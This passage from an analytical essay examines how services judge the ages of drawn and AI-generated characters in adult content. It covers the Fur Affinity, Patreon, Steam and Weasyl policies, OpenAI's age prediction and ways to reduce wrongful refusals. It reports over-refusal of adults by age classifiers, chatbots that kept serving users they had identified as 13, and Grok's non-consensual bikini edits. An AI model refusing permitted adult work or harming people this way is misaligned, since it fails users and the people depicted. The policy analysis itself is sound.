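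Real styles probably do some of both. Many artists give old characters wrinkles and white hair, so *r* may be fairly high between 40 and 70. The problem is probably worst between about 15 and 30, where an artist who draws smooth skin and simple features has few ways to show age in a face.

### How well do viewers and programs judge drawn characters?

The large tests described earlier do not show what happens to art styles in which adults look young, because NIST tested no drawings and OpenAI did not design its 2024 classifier to tell drawn children from drawn adults.

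It would not be hard to measure *r* directly for each style. Artists could draw ordinary clothed portraits of the same characters at 14, 17, 20, 25 and 40, and viewers and programs could estimate the ages without knowing what the artist intended. With 25 viewers per drawing, one character drawn at 17 and at 40 would be enough to measure *r* to within about 0.08, but only for that character and that artist. Testers would need many artists to draw conclusions about anime in general.

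They would also need separate panels of people who know the style and people who don't. A regular reader of manga has seen thousands of characters with huge eyes and may correct for them without thinking, while a newcomer may judge the face as if it were a real person's. Viewers can make such corrections. Hardly anyone takes Elmer Fudd, the bald hunter in the Bugs Bunny cartoons, for a child, even though his head is very large for his body.

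### What could a rule use instead of the face?

Artists often measure a figure's height in heads. A user of the art site Fur Affinity collected some of these ratios in *FA - Stop Making Stupid Rules*, a post arguing against age rules based on proportions. In the guide the post relies on, a newborn is four heads tall, a child six, a teenager and an elderly person both seven, a young adult seven and a half, and an adult eight. In a separate drawing guide, a chibi character is between 1.75 and three heads tall.

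The human scale therefore makes every chibi character younger than a newborn, so it can't be used to judge their ages. Comparing chibi characters with each other makes more sense but is still difficult. A young adult's height-to-head ratio is only about 7% larger than a teenager's, while chibi ratios range from 1.75 to 3, a difference of 71%. If a moderator compares characters by two chibi artists, the difference in ratio will mostly reflect the artists' styles.

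Comparing characters by the same artist can help show whether one is an adult. If an artist draws mothers three heads tall and their teenage daughters two and a half, a new character who is three heads tall probably isn't a teenager. But many pictures show one character alone, and some artists give everyone the same body.

The other cues have nothing to do with anatomy, and each can mislead in both directions.

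| Cue | An adult it can make look under age | A minor it can make look adult |
|---|---|---|
| Proportions relative to adults in the same style | A short adult, such as one with dwarfism | A tall teenager |
| Setting | A teacher in a classroom | A teenager at home or on holiday |
| Occupation | A mature student | A teenage soldier or ruler in an adventure story |
| Behaviour | A playful or naive adult | A solemn, capable teenager |
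| Stated age | A member of a species that matures at 10 | A character whose creator has typed a false age |

*Regarding Upload Policy 2.7*, another post by a Fur Affinity user, cites a real example of the species that matures at 10, the krogan of the *Mass Effect* game series. A rule based only on whether a character's stated age is under 18 would count a 12-year-old krogan as a minor. Such cases are rare, and a service could reasonably accept wrongly refusing a few of them. A more serious weakness of relying on stated age is that a creator can easily type an adult one.

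A picture's setting or a character's job is harder to fake without changing the work, so these cues are better evidence of age when they fit the rest of the story. They are most useful in extreme cases. A character who runs a law firm and has grown-up children is almost certainly meant to be an adult, but a character in a café could be almost any age.

Styles in which adults look young cause particular trouble for services that go by whichever clue suggests the youngest age. In the earlier example of three checks, each wrongly flagged 10% of adult characters and missed 30% of minors. In a style where everyone looks young, the appearance check might flag 90% of adults and 95% of minors. If the errors are independent, only 8% of adults and 0.45% of minors then pass all three checks. If the service drops the appearance check for this style, 81% of adults pass, but so do 9% of minors. The appearance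 check therefore stops 19 out of every 20 minors who would otherwise pass, but also nine out of every ten adults.

### Fur Affinity's rule on childlike proportions

Fur Affinity hosts *furry* art, which features animal characters with human traits. Users can join at 13, but only adults may view its adult section, and its Upload Policy bans sexual art of minors. On 19 May 2023, the site announced a change to section 2.7 of that policy, and an argument followed about when a cartoon animal, such as a lizard, counts as a minor.

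Accounts differ even on how much the rule changed. Flayrah's *Tagging and filtering as an alternative to content bans* (2023), an opinion article on a furry news site, describes a new ban on adult art of characters with childlike proportions and says the staff later named particular Pokémon and Digimon. A commenter on *Regarding Upload Policy 2.7* thought the change to the rule was tiny, saying that the old definition of a minor covered humanoids and adolescent animals and that the site had only added "or fantasy creatures". The commenter reasoned that since a drawn fox could already count as a minor, it made sense that a drawn unicorn could too. The commenter blamed the uproar on how the staff explained the rule, because they tried to turn a snap judgement about a picture into a list of body measurements.

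*Regarding Upload Policy 2.7* quotes from those explanations. The second of three announcements said that the policy was "not concerned with whether or not a character is emotionally mature", and that chibi art might not be allowed in some circumstances. Moderators would consider context. The post argues that a content rule should catch everything it is meant to catch, catch nothing else, and be clear enough for users to apply themselves, and that this policy met none of these standards. In its view, the policy would catch small adult characters and whole art styles but miss a character with an adult body and an infant's mind, and nobody could predict how a moderator would interpret the context.

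The objection about minds has some force, since JanitorAI and ISEKAI ZERO treat a character with a child's mind as a minor. But the writer bases it on the idea that sexual images of minors are wrong because minors can't consent, and no drawn character can consent. A site that worries about what a picture appears to show has good reason to start with appearance.

How moderators applied the rule is less clear. The writer sent in several pictures that seemed at risk, and a moderator replied a few days later that all of them were acceptable. But a commenter on the post said staff had told other artists, who drew in chibi styles or drew short adult characters, that their work would break the rule. Both accounts can be true if moderators judged each picture separately, but an artist with a gallery of several hundred pictures would still not know which ones were allowed.

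The site asked for feedback. According to one participant, hundreds of users posted nearly a thousand messages in just over three days before a moderator closed the channel and directed people to individual support tickets. The staff later revised the wording, and at least one critic took this as a sign that they had listened. In 2024 the site updated its rules again, after suspending artists who thought their work was allowed. *A bit of concern over the new policy update* described the new terms as clearer and stricter, but complained that the site had still not said whether they covered adults drawn in a chibi style.

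These accounts come mostly from people who opposed the rule, so they probably make the staff look more arbitrary than they were. Still, a user could reasonably ask the same question in 2024 as in 2023, which suggests a year of revisions had not settled it.

### Patreon treats drawn and realistic people differently

Patreon, where fans pay creators for regular work, has different rules for AI-generated people in adult work depending on the art style. *Mid-year 2024 policy updates, shaped by your feedback* introduced Patreon's first rule on "hyperrealistic" AI images in adult work. The current version allows a hyperrealistic person on an adult page only if the person is real and has documented their consent. It allows illustrated and animated people without such documents.

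Patreon describes hyperrealistic pictures as having natural lighting, human anatomy and fine details such as pores and individual eyelashes. It describes illustrated pictures as having a flat or painterly look, or "stylized, exaggerated, or distorted features", and gives anime, comics and cartoons as examples. It publishes a sample picture of each style. A semi-realistic painting with visible brush strokes and individual eyelashes would have features of both.

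In adult AI work, Patreon doesn't allow realistic invented people, and documents can settle a real person's age. Illustrated characters are therefore the only invented people whose age Patreon has to judge, but their age is also the hardest to judge.

Patreon's test for art styles in which adults look young is whether the subjects are clearly adults. In December 2025, Patreon (2025) proposed that subjects of animated or illustrated adult works must be "unmistakably represented as adults". It finalised the rule in March 2026, after a livestream, an online discussion and emails from creators. The final version, in Patreon's *Q4 2025 policy updates, now finalized with your input* (2026), requires subjects to be "unmistakably interpreted to be adults and not minors".

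The change from "represented" to "interpreted" may be accidental, since both words come from summaries of the guidelines. Taken literally, though, it matters a good deal, because an artist can represent a character as an adult by giving her a job and a mortgage, but whether viewers interpret her as an adult depends on what they see. The final wording is closer to the view that a character is as old as most viewers think she is.

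After creators told Patreon that its rules and decisions on adult work felt vague, it listed some of the factors it considers. They include physical development and features, the title, description and tags, and objects or settings associated with childhood, such as schools and cribs. The list doesn't cover how Patreon weighs a young-looking face against a description that makes the character 40, or whether moderators compare a character's features with those of real adults or those of other adults in the same style. A chibi character's exaggerated head helps to qualify the picture as an illustration, but it may also count against the character as a physical feature.

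Objects in a picture can also be misleading evidence of age. 404 Media reported that Patreon had removed artists whose work involves adults who role-play with nappies and other baby items. One artist said he had never drawn anything sexual or suggestive, and that Patreon did not answer when he asked which picture had broken the rule. A crib is strong evidence of a young child in most pictures, but not in a genre about adults who use cribs. Patreon may have decided to ban such art whatever the characters' ages, which would be a rule about a theme, like Fanvue's. If so, telling artists that directly would help them.

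### Steam's removals of visual novels

Steam, an online computer game shop run by the American company Valve, sells *visual novels*, which tell a story through text and mostly still pictures, often in an anime style. In 2018 Valve gave several developers until the end of the month to remove pornographic content from their games. GamesBeat's *Valve’s move to censor visual novels undoes its Steam Direct promises* reported that the policy affected almost only games with anime-style characters.

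Valve later said it would sell any game that wasn't illegal or "straight up trolling". It then removed the pages of several visual novels, including *Cross Love*, *Hello Goodbye* and *MaoMao Discovery Team*. According to Kotaku Australia, developers said Valve objected to "child exploitation" and seemed to define this partly as nudity or sex scenes with characters in high school. MCV's *Steam is banning games featuring sex and characters that look underage* adds that some removed games featured young-looking characters who were supposedly of age. Top Hat Studios, which made *Cross Love*, complained publicly to Valve, and other developers insisted their games were legal. Another developer, whose game Steam had rejected, told MCV that reviewers were extremely strict about characters who might be seen as underage.

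Valve had already reviewed *Bokuten*, published by MangaGamer, and cleared it for sale before the dispute over the game began. Valve's spokesman, Lombardi, alleged that an optional adult patch activated sexual scenes with underage characters. MangaGamer's John Pickett denied this to the Daily Dot and said that Steam's servers carried no adult content for the game. He also accused Valve of making a similar false claim about another game and called its reviewers biased against anything with anime art.

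The pattern in the removals doesn't prove that Valve was biased against anime art. If 90% of the games with sexual content on Steam used anime art, and reviewers removed 10% of the games in every style, 90% of the removed games would be anime. Showing bias would require comparing games with the same setting and stated ages but different art, to see whether Valve removed the anime ones more often.

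School settings make it even harder to tell why Valve removed a game. Valve could have removed it because it was set among school pupils, as ISEKAI ZERO's rules would require, without considering the characters' eyes. It could also have noticed the school only because the characters looked young. The developers' complaints don't show which happened, and only a specific reason from Valve for each removal would.

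### A style is not an age, but it can be an excuse

Artists argue that a drawing style does not determine a character's age. *FA - Stop Making Stupid Rules* points out that a test based on body proportions would flag Elmer Fudd, Porky Pig and most *fursuits*, the animal costumes that furry fans wear. It concludes that a site should instead go by the character's age in the story.

The first half of this argument is right, at least about a test that uses measurements alone, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Elmer Fudd looks like an adult, even to viewers who have never heard his age, because he is bald, carries a gun and hunts for sport. If a character looks like a child even to people who know the style well, the style does not explain why, and an adult age in the story does little to change what the picture shows.

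People who want strict rules suspect that style is often a cover for sexual images of children. One commenter on the Flayrah article dismissed the whole case against bans as a defence of a "loophole" for such images, and noted that a website's standards do not stop anyone from drawing. The suspicion is a reasonable warning about motives, since a person who wants such images has every reason to blame the art style when challenged. But an artist who has drawn everyone with large eyes for twenty years could truthfully say the same. The explanation is therefore poor evidence either way, much like a stated age of 18.

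Flayrah proposes tags and filters instead, so that each user can hide the pictures they dislike. Filters would help people who find such art upsetting, but they wouldn't address the fear that it encourages abuse. The article concedes that filters can't help where the law bans the content.

### Does a style-relative test keep the protection?

A *style-relative test* asks whether a character looks adult compared with other adults in the same style. Another furry art site, Weasyl, had a version of it by December 2020. Its *Community Guidelines* banned sexual art of characters with childlike proportions but exempted "stylized depictions of adults that incorporate childlike proportions", giving chibi as the example. Staff could still remove a picture if the character appeared to be under 18.

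The exception applies only to depictions of adults, so a moderator must first decide whether the character is an adult. She can't use proportions to decide, so in practice she has to look at the rest of the picture, the text and the original work. Weasyl's rule is still better than a flat ban on childlike proportions, because it keeps her from rejecting a clearly adult character for its proportions, but it helps little when a character's age is unclear.

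How much protection remains depends on *r*. In a style that only makes characters look younger, adults and teenagers still look different, and someone who knows the style can tell them apart. The test then passes more adults without passing more minors. In a style that hides age, adults and teenagers look alike, so comparing them doesn't help, and a service must either rely on setting and story or refuse nearly all characters.

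Even where the test works, people can disagree about which adult characters to use for comparison. An artist might choose the youngest-looking adults in the style, while a cautious moderator might choose the oldest-looking. Published characters with well-established ages would be a fairer reference than examples the artist supplies. But "anime" ranges from near-realistic drawing to chibi, so somebody still has to decide which characters belong to the same style.

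The law may not make the same allowance. An English jury goes by the impression a drawing gives, and jurors who rarely see anime may not adjust for the style as a fan would. If a service allows a character because she looks 25 by the standards of her style, a court could still see a girl of 15. In countries with this kind of law, a service has a legal reason to ask both people who know the style and people who don't how old a character in a sexual picture looks, and to refuse the picture if most of those unfamiliar with the style see a child. This reason is much weaker for an ordinary picture of a chibi couple at their wedding, which a service can allow without settling how old they look.

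## How can a margin be set so that fewer adults are refused?

A service can use several methods to refuse fewer adults, but most of these methods introduce a new kind of mistake, and some don't work at all for invented people.

### A different margin for each kind of request

The rule that sets the margin already lets it vary, because *k*, the number of times worse a wrongful pass is than a wrongful refusal, depends on what the picture shows. An explicit picture of a minor does grave harm, while a picture of a minor in swimwear or kissing usually does less. An ordinary portrait does none, so the service has no reason to ask about age.

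The table uses illustrative values of *k*, with a standard deviation of 3.5 years and minors as common as adults.

| Request | *k* | Challenge age | 17-year-olds passed | 22-year-olds refused | 30-year-olds refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit image | 100 | 26.2 | 0.4% | 88% | 14% |
| Swimwear or romance | 3 | 20.4 | 17% | 32% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary portrait | none | no check | all | none | none |

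The last row helps the 34-year-old with a childlike face most, because she gets her wedding video without anyone having to judge how old she looks.

According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a user whom the company's software suspects is under 18 sees less graphic violence and can't have sexual or romantic roleplay, but can still use the chatbot to learn, create and ask questions. An adult whom the software mistakes for a minor can therefore still get the same help with tasks such as making a spreadsheet.

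OpenAI also planned to treat text differently from other media in its "adult mode", which would have allowed erotic conversations but no explicit images, audio or video, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* (2026). The cost rule can support this distinction, since a realistic picture carries more legal risk than a written scene. OpenAI postponed the launch indefinitely in March 2026.

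The weakness is that the service must judge severity as well as age, and will sometimes get severity wrong. If it mistakes 5% of explicit requests for swimwear requests, the share of 17-year-olds who pass the age check for explicit requests rises from 0.4% to about 1.2%. The further apart the challenge ages are, the more 17-year-olds these mistakes let through.

The severity of a picture also depends on whether the person shown consented to it, as well as on how much skin it shows. Many of the Grok pictures put real people in bikinis without their consent, and a narrow age margin for swimwear would have allowed the pictures of most of the adults. A service therefore needs a consent rule for edits of real people before it relaxes the age rule for mild pictures.

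### A second check where a real person exists

In January 2026 OpenAI began predicting which ChatGPT accounts belong to people under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists some of the evidence, including how long the account has existed, when the user is active and what age the user gave. If OpenAI is not confident about someone's age, it gives them the more restricted version by default.

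An adult can then prove her age through Persona, an outside company that asks for a live selfie, an identity document or both, depending on the country. OpenAI says that Persona deletes any selfie or document within seven days. OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. It also stops running age prediction on the account, so an adult whom the software would keep misjudging has to prove her age only once.

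A selfie check is useful because a person's face has little to do with the hours at which she uses a chatbot, so a check based on her face and one based on her usage should rarely make the same mistake. But an adult who looks 15 may fail both, and she would then need to show an identity document.

A second check helps more when more people use it. In the bell-curve model, 80% of 22-year-olds are refused at a challenge age of 25. If nine in ten of those refused then proved their age, 8% of all 22-year-olds would still be refused, compared with 40% if half did.

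Some adults don't want to send a selfie to prove their age. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adult subscribers stuck in the teen version and quotes one who would rather cancel than send a selfie. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* (2026) mentions similar complaints. These complaints show that adults are sometimes mistaken for teens, but neither article gives an error rate.

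Other adults may not be able to verify their age. In January OpenAI promised wrongly classified adults that they would "always" have a quick way to restore full access. According to its current help page, verification is not available to every account. OpenAI now promises verification at any time only to adults whose accounts were moved out of the adult version by an updated age prediction.

The software has also misclassified minors as adults, about 12% of the time according to a March 2026 report in The Wall Street Journal. Engadget says this was the rate "at one point", and The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* says "at times", so the rate may be different now. Both say about 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week, and 12% of that is 12 million people. OpenAI told the Journal that its software performed to industry standards and that no such system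 would ever be foolproof.

The 12% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of adults were misclassified as minors. OpenAI could cut it sharply by treating every user whose age is in doubt as a minor, but that would wrongly restrict more adults. The figure also doesn't show how many of the misclassified minors were 17 and how many were 13.

OpenAI did worse in an outside test later that year. For *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the American non-profit Common Sense Media registered several accounts to 19-year-olds, and its testers then posed as young teenagers for seven days. According to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users*, they sent 982 messages about things like puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. In some messages, they said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies, but none of the accounts moved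 to the teen version.

If the software missed only 12% of minors, it would miss all of three independent accounts about once in 600 tries, which suggests that the test result wasn't just bad luck. A week may have been too short, since the software also considers how people use an account over time. Adults working through a list of prompts may also not behave like teenagers in other respects. But neither possibility explains why a user who says she is 13 should keep an adult account.

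All of this concerns the user, and a 40-year-old's passport doesn't show the age of someone else in a photograph he uploads. If the picture shows the user, a service could compare the user's face with the document and ask for evidence of the picture's date. If it shows someone else, the service would have to contact that person, who could either refuse or prove their age and agree to the edit. That is slow, but the service needs that person's consent for a sexual edit anyway.

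A second check can also wrongly pass more minors than the first. At a challenge age of 25, about 1% of 17-year-olds pass the first check. If the second check wrongly clears 2% of the rest, the total rises to about 3%.

### Making the character look older

A service can draw an invented adult a few years older instead of refusing the request. Civitai, a site where people share image-generating models and make pictures with them, tried something close to this in December 2023. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* describes an *embedding*, a small add-on that changes what a model tends to draw. Whenever Civitai detected a mature theme in a prompt, it automatically applied the embedding to push the model away from drawing children, and users could not turn it off.

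The embedding was also a simple severity rule, because it left other prompts unchanged. Civitai had applied it to more than 1.4 million images by the evening of the first day. That shows how easily a service can use the method, but not how well it worked. Civitai claimed only that the embedding pushed the model as far as the technology allowed.

Calculations suggest that aiming for an older age would help. In the earlier example, where pictures' apparent ages varied around the requested age with a standard deviation of 3 years, aiming for 25 instead of 20 cut the share that looked under 18 from a quarter to 1%. Aiming higher also reduces refusals when the service checks the finished picture. With the usual error in judging age, only 14% of pictures aimed at 20 would pass a check at 25, compared with 86% of those aimed at 30.

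Most users who want a picture of an adult lose little if the service draws the person a few years older instead of refusing. A novelist whose characters are first-year students loses more, but she still gets a picture. In an art style that hides age, a few extra years barely show, so the service would have to add a clear sign of age, such as grey hair, to make a difference.

Altering pictures to make people look older works badly for adults who really look young. A health educator who needs a picture of a woman with Turner syndrome could receive one of a taller woman with an older face, which would be wrong for her leaflet. If the service did this to every picture of adults with growth conditions, people who look like them would disappear from its output. The user may also not notice a silent change, whereas a refusal tells her that something has gone wrong. Some Civitai users were puzzled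 to find the new embedding attached to their images. A service should say what it has changed and, for pictures that aren't sexual, let the user undo it.

Making someone look older is unsafe when the photograph shows a real person. If a service made a 17-year-old look 25, a later check or an investigator would find it harder to recognise the picture as one of a minor. A service should use this method only for people it has invented.

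### Weighing the clues together

A service that judges age by the youngest clue refuses a character as soon as one detail suggests a minor. It could instead weigh how strongly each detail suggests a minor or an adult, and refuse only if the combined probability that the character is a minor is too high.

The novelist's carpenter and teacher both have dwarfism. If 10% of such requests involve minors, and descriptions of small bodies are four times as common in stories about minors as in stories about adults, that clue alone raises the probability that the characters are minors to 31%. The stated ages of 38 and 41 might halve the odds, lowering the probability to 18%. If careers and a plot about middle age are 20 times as common in stories about adults, the probability falls to about 1%. A service with *k* = 20 refuses when the probability is above 4.8%, so it should write the scene.

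These figures are invented, and the last step assumes that the clues are independent. They may not be, because someone who types a false age may also type a false career. If that made the careers and the plot only three times as common in stories about adults, the probability would be about 7%, and the service should refuse. Long, consistent stories are better evidence than a line of biography because they are harder to fake.

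Some evidence suggests that chatbots estimate age better from several clues than from one. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) reports 1,050 experiments on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity, mostly about users under 13. The researchers wrote messages that matched school curricula and the age ratings of television shows and games. When a message stated the user's age or school year, the chatbots estimated age with 93–99% accuracy. When the messages contained only hints, accuracy rose from 19% to 42% as the hints accumulated.

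None of the five systems blocked the users it had identified as children, even though their makers' policies bar under-13s. Google makes an exception for accounts that parents supervise. ChatGPT's replies to the supposed 13-year-old in the Common Sense Media test fit the same pattern. A good age estimate helps a service only if the part of the system that applies the rules receives it.

Combining clues works better for text than for pictures. In a picture, a strong backstory could outweigh a face that nearly everyone sees as a child's, but a court in England or Canada would not accept the backstory. For realistic sexual images, the service should therefore refuse whenever most viewers would see a minor, and use the other clues only for the remaining characters. It could also leave height and disability out of the calculation.

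This method's decisions are also harder to explain. If a character's profile lacks an age, JanitorAI can tell the creator to add one. A service that has weighed 30 details may be unable to say which one to change, so its users will need another way to challenge the result.

### Human review and appeal

In 2023, Civitai's users had a basic way to appeal blocked requests. OctoML, the company that generated the site's pictures, added a filter that blocked sexually explicit images, and a Civitai community manager warned that it would probably block harmless ones too. When 404 Media requested an image of a nude woman, the service blocked the request and showed the message "Is this a mistake?" with a link to OctoML's contact form.

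OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* tells ChatGPT users who fail the age check too many times to contact Support, and says that the teen protections may stay in place after an unsuccessful check. The limit on attempts is sensible, but it makes human help more important for adults whose age the software keeps getting wrong.

A reviewer who looks at the same face will often make the same mistake as the software. An appeal helps most when it gives the reviewer new evidence, such as a document, the rest of the novel or other characters by the same artist. The reviewer of the Turner syndrome leaflet could read its text, which the image filter presumably did not process.

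Users give up some privacy when they submit new evidence. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s* describes the selfie check as an appeals process that depends on biometric data, and criticizes OpenAI for not labeling it plainly. The loss of privacy is greater for sexual content, because the user may have to show a stranger an intimate picture or an unpublished love scene. If a company kept such files together with identity documents and leaked them, it could do serious damage. A service can reduce the risk by letting a separate company check documents, as OpenAI does, and by keeping only the result.

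Reviewers have limited time, too. If a service refuses a million requests a day and users appeal 1% of the refusals, reviewing the appeals at three minutes each takes 500 hours a day, or about 63 eight-hour shifts. Reviewers may also have to look at disturbing material all day.

Better software can reduce that load. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a new classifier for child sexual abuse images. In early tests it flagged 48% fewer images than the older method but caught the same number of abusive ones, according to *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (The Indian Express, 2026). The article gives only these relative figures. If the older method flagged 1,000 images and 100 were abusive, reviewers would now see 420 false alarms instead of 900. If only 10 were abusive, they would see 510 instead of 990. The figures also don't measure how the classifier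 handles adults who look about 17.

A service that can't review every decision should review penalties first. Refusing one picture of a character who looks 20 does little harm, and the user can usually ask for an older one. But OpenAI announced that it would suspend accounts for 24 hours when users try to generate child sexual abuse material. If the software has mistaken an adult character for a minor, an appeal that takes two days would come too late to lift the suspension, though it could still clear the user's record.

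### What should a provider publish?

Outsiders need both error rates at the threshold the service uses. Otherwise a provider could, for example, report its wrongful passes at a threshold of 25 and its wrongful refusals at 18, and both rates would look low even though no single threshold achieves both.

A useful report would also give the rates for each year of age near 18 and break them down by sex, ethnic background and art style. It would include adults with growth conditions and, if the margin varies with severity, give the results for each severity level. It should also say how many refusals users appealed and how many the service reversed. Reversals alone are a poor measure of wrongful refusals, because many adults will give up or go elsewhere instead of appealing.

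OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that the company's system cards now include tests of how its models respond to under-18s on subjects such as self-harm and sexual content, and that OpenAI will "measure and publish what we are learning". Those tests don't measure how often the age prediction mistakes a teenager for an adult or the reverse, and the 12% figure became public through a newspaper.

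Breaking results down by group takes many more pictures of minors than of adults. To measure a wrongful-pass rate of about 1% to within half a percentage point, a tester needs roughly 1,500 people aged 17. About 400 adults of a given age are enough to measure a refusal rate to within five points. Testing eight groups would therefore take 12,000 people aged 17 but only 3,200 adults. A provider could publish refusal rates by group fairly soon, even if it took years to measure wrongful passes by group.

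Nobody can lawfully build the most realistic test set, which would consist of sexual images of 17-year-olds and young adults. American law also prohibits testers from trying to make a model produce such images. Testers are left with the substitutes already described, which are clothed photographs of people of known age and, for drawings, clothed characters whose ages the artist has chosen.

Tests on clothed photographs may overstate the software's accuracy, because sexual pictures often have different lighting, poses and make-up. A provider could partly check this with legal images of adult performers who have documents proving their age and agree to the test, but that would reveal only how often adults are wrongly refused. To find out how often minors are wrongly passed as adults, it could ask an organisation that already handles abuse material lawfully to run the software and report only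 the numbers. OpenAI developed its new classifier with NCMEC, so such a partnership is possible.

Even clothed photographs of 17-year-olds raise ethical problems. The teenagers and their parents should both consent to their use and be able to withdraw later. If the tester published the pictures, anyone could copy them and use them to make sexual images of the volunteers. Providers could also train their software on a public set and then score well on it without getting better at judging other people's ages.

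Some researchers avoid using children's data. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* used messages from its own researchers, who knew of no existing collection of children's conversations with chatbots, and Common Sense Media used testers with invented teenage personas. This protects children, but real children might not write the same things. Faces are harder to imitate, and generated faces have no true age, so a test of photographs needs photographs of real teenagers. The safest arrangement is probably for an independent laboratory to keep the pictures private, run each provider's software on them and publish the error rates, much as NIST already does for age checks on users.
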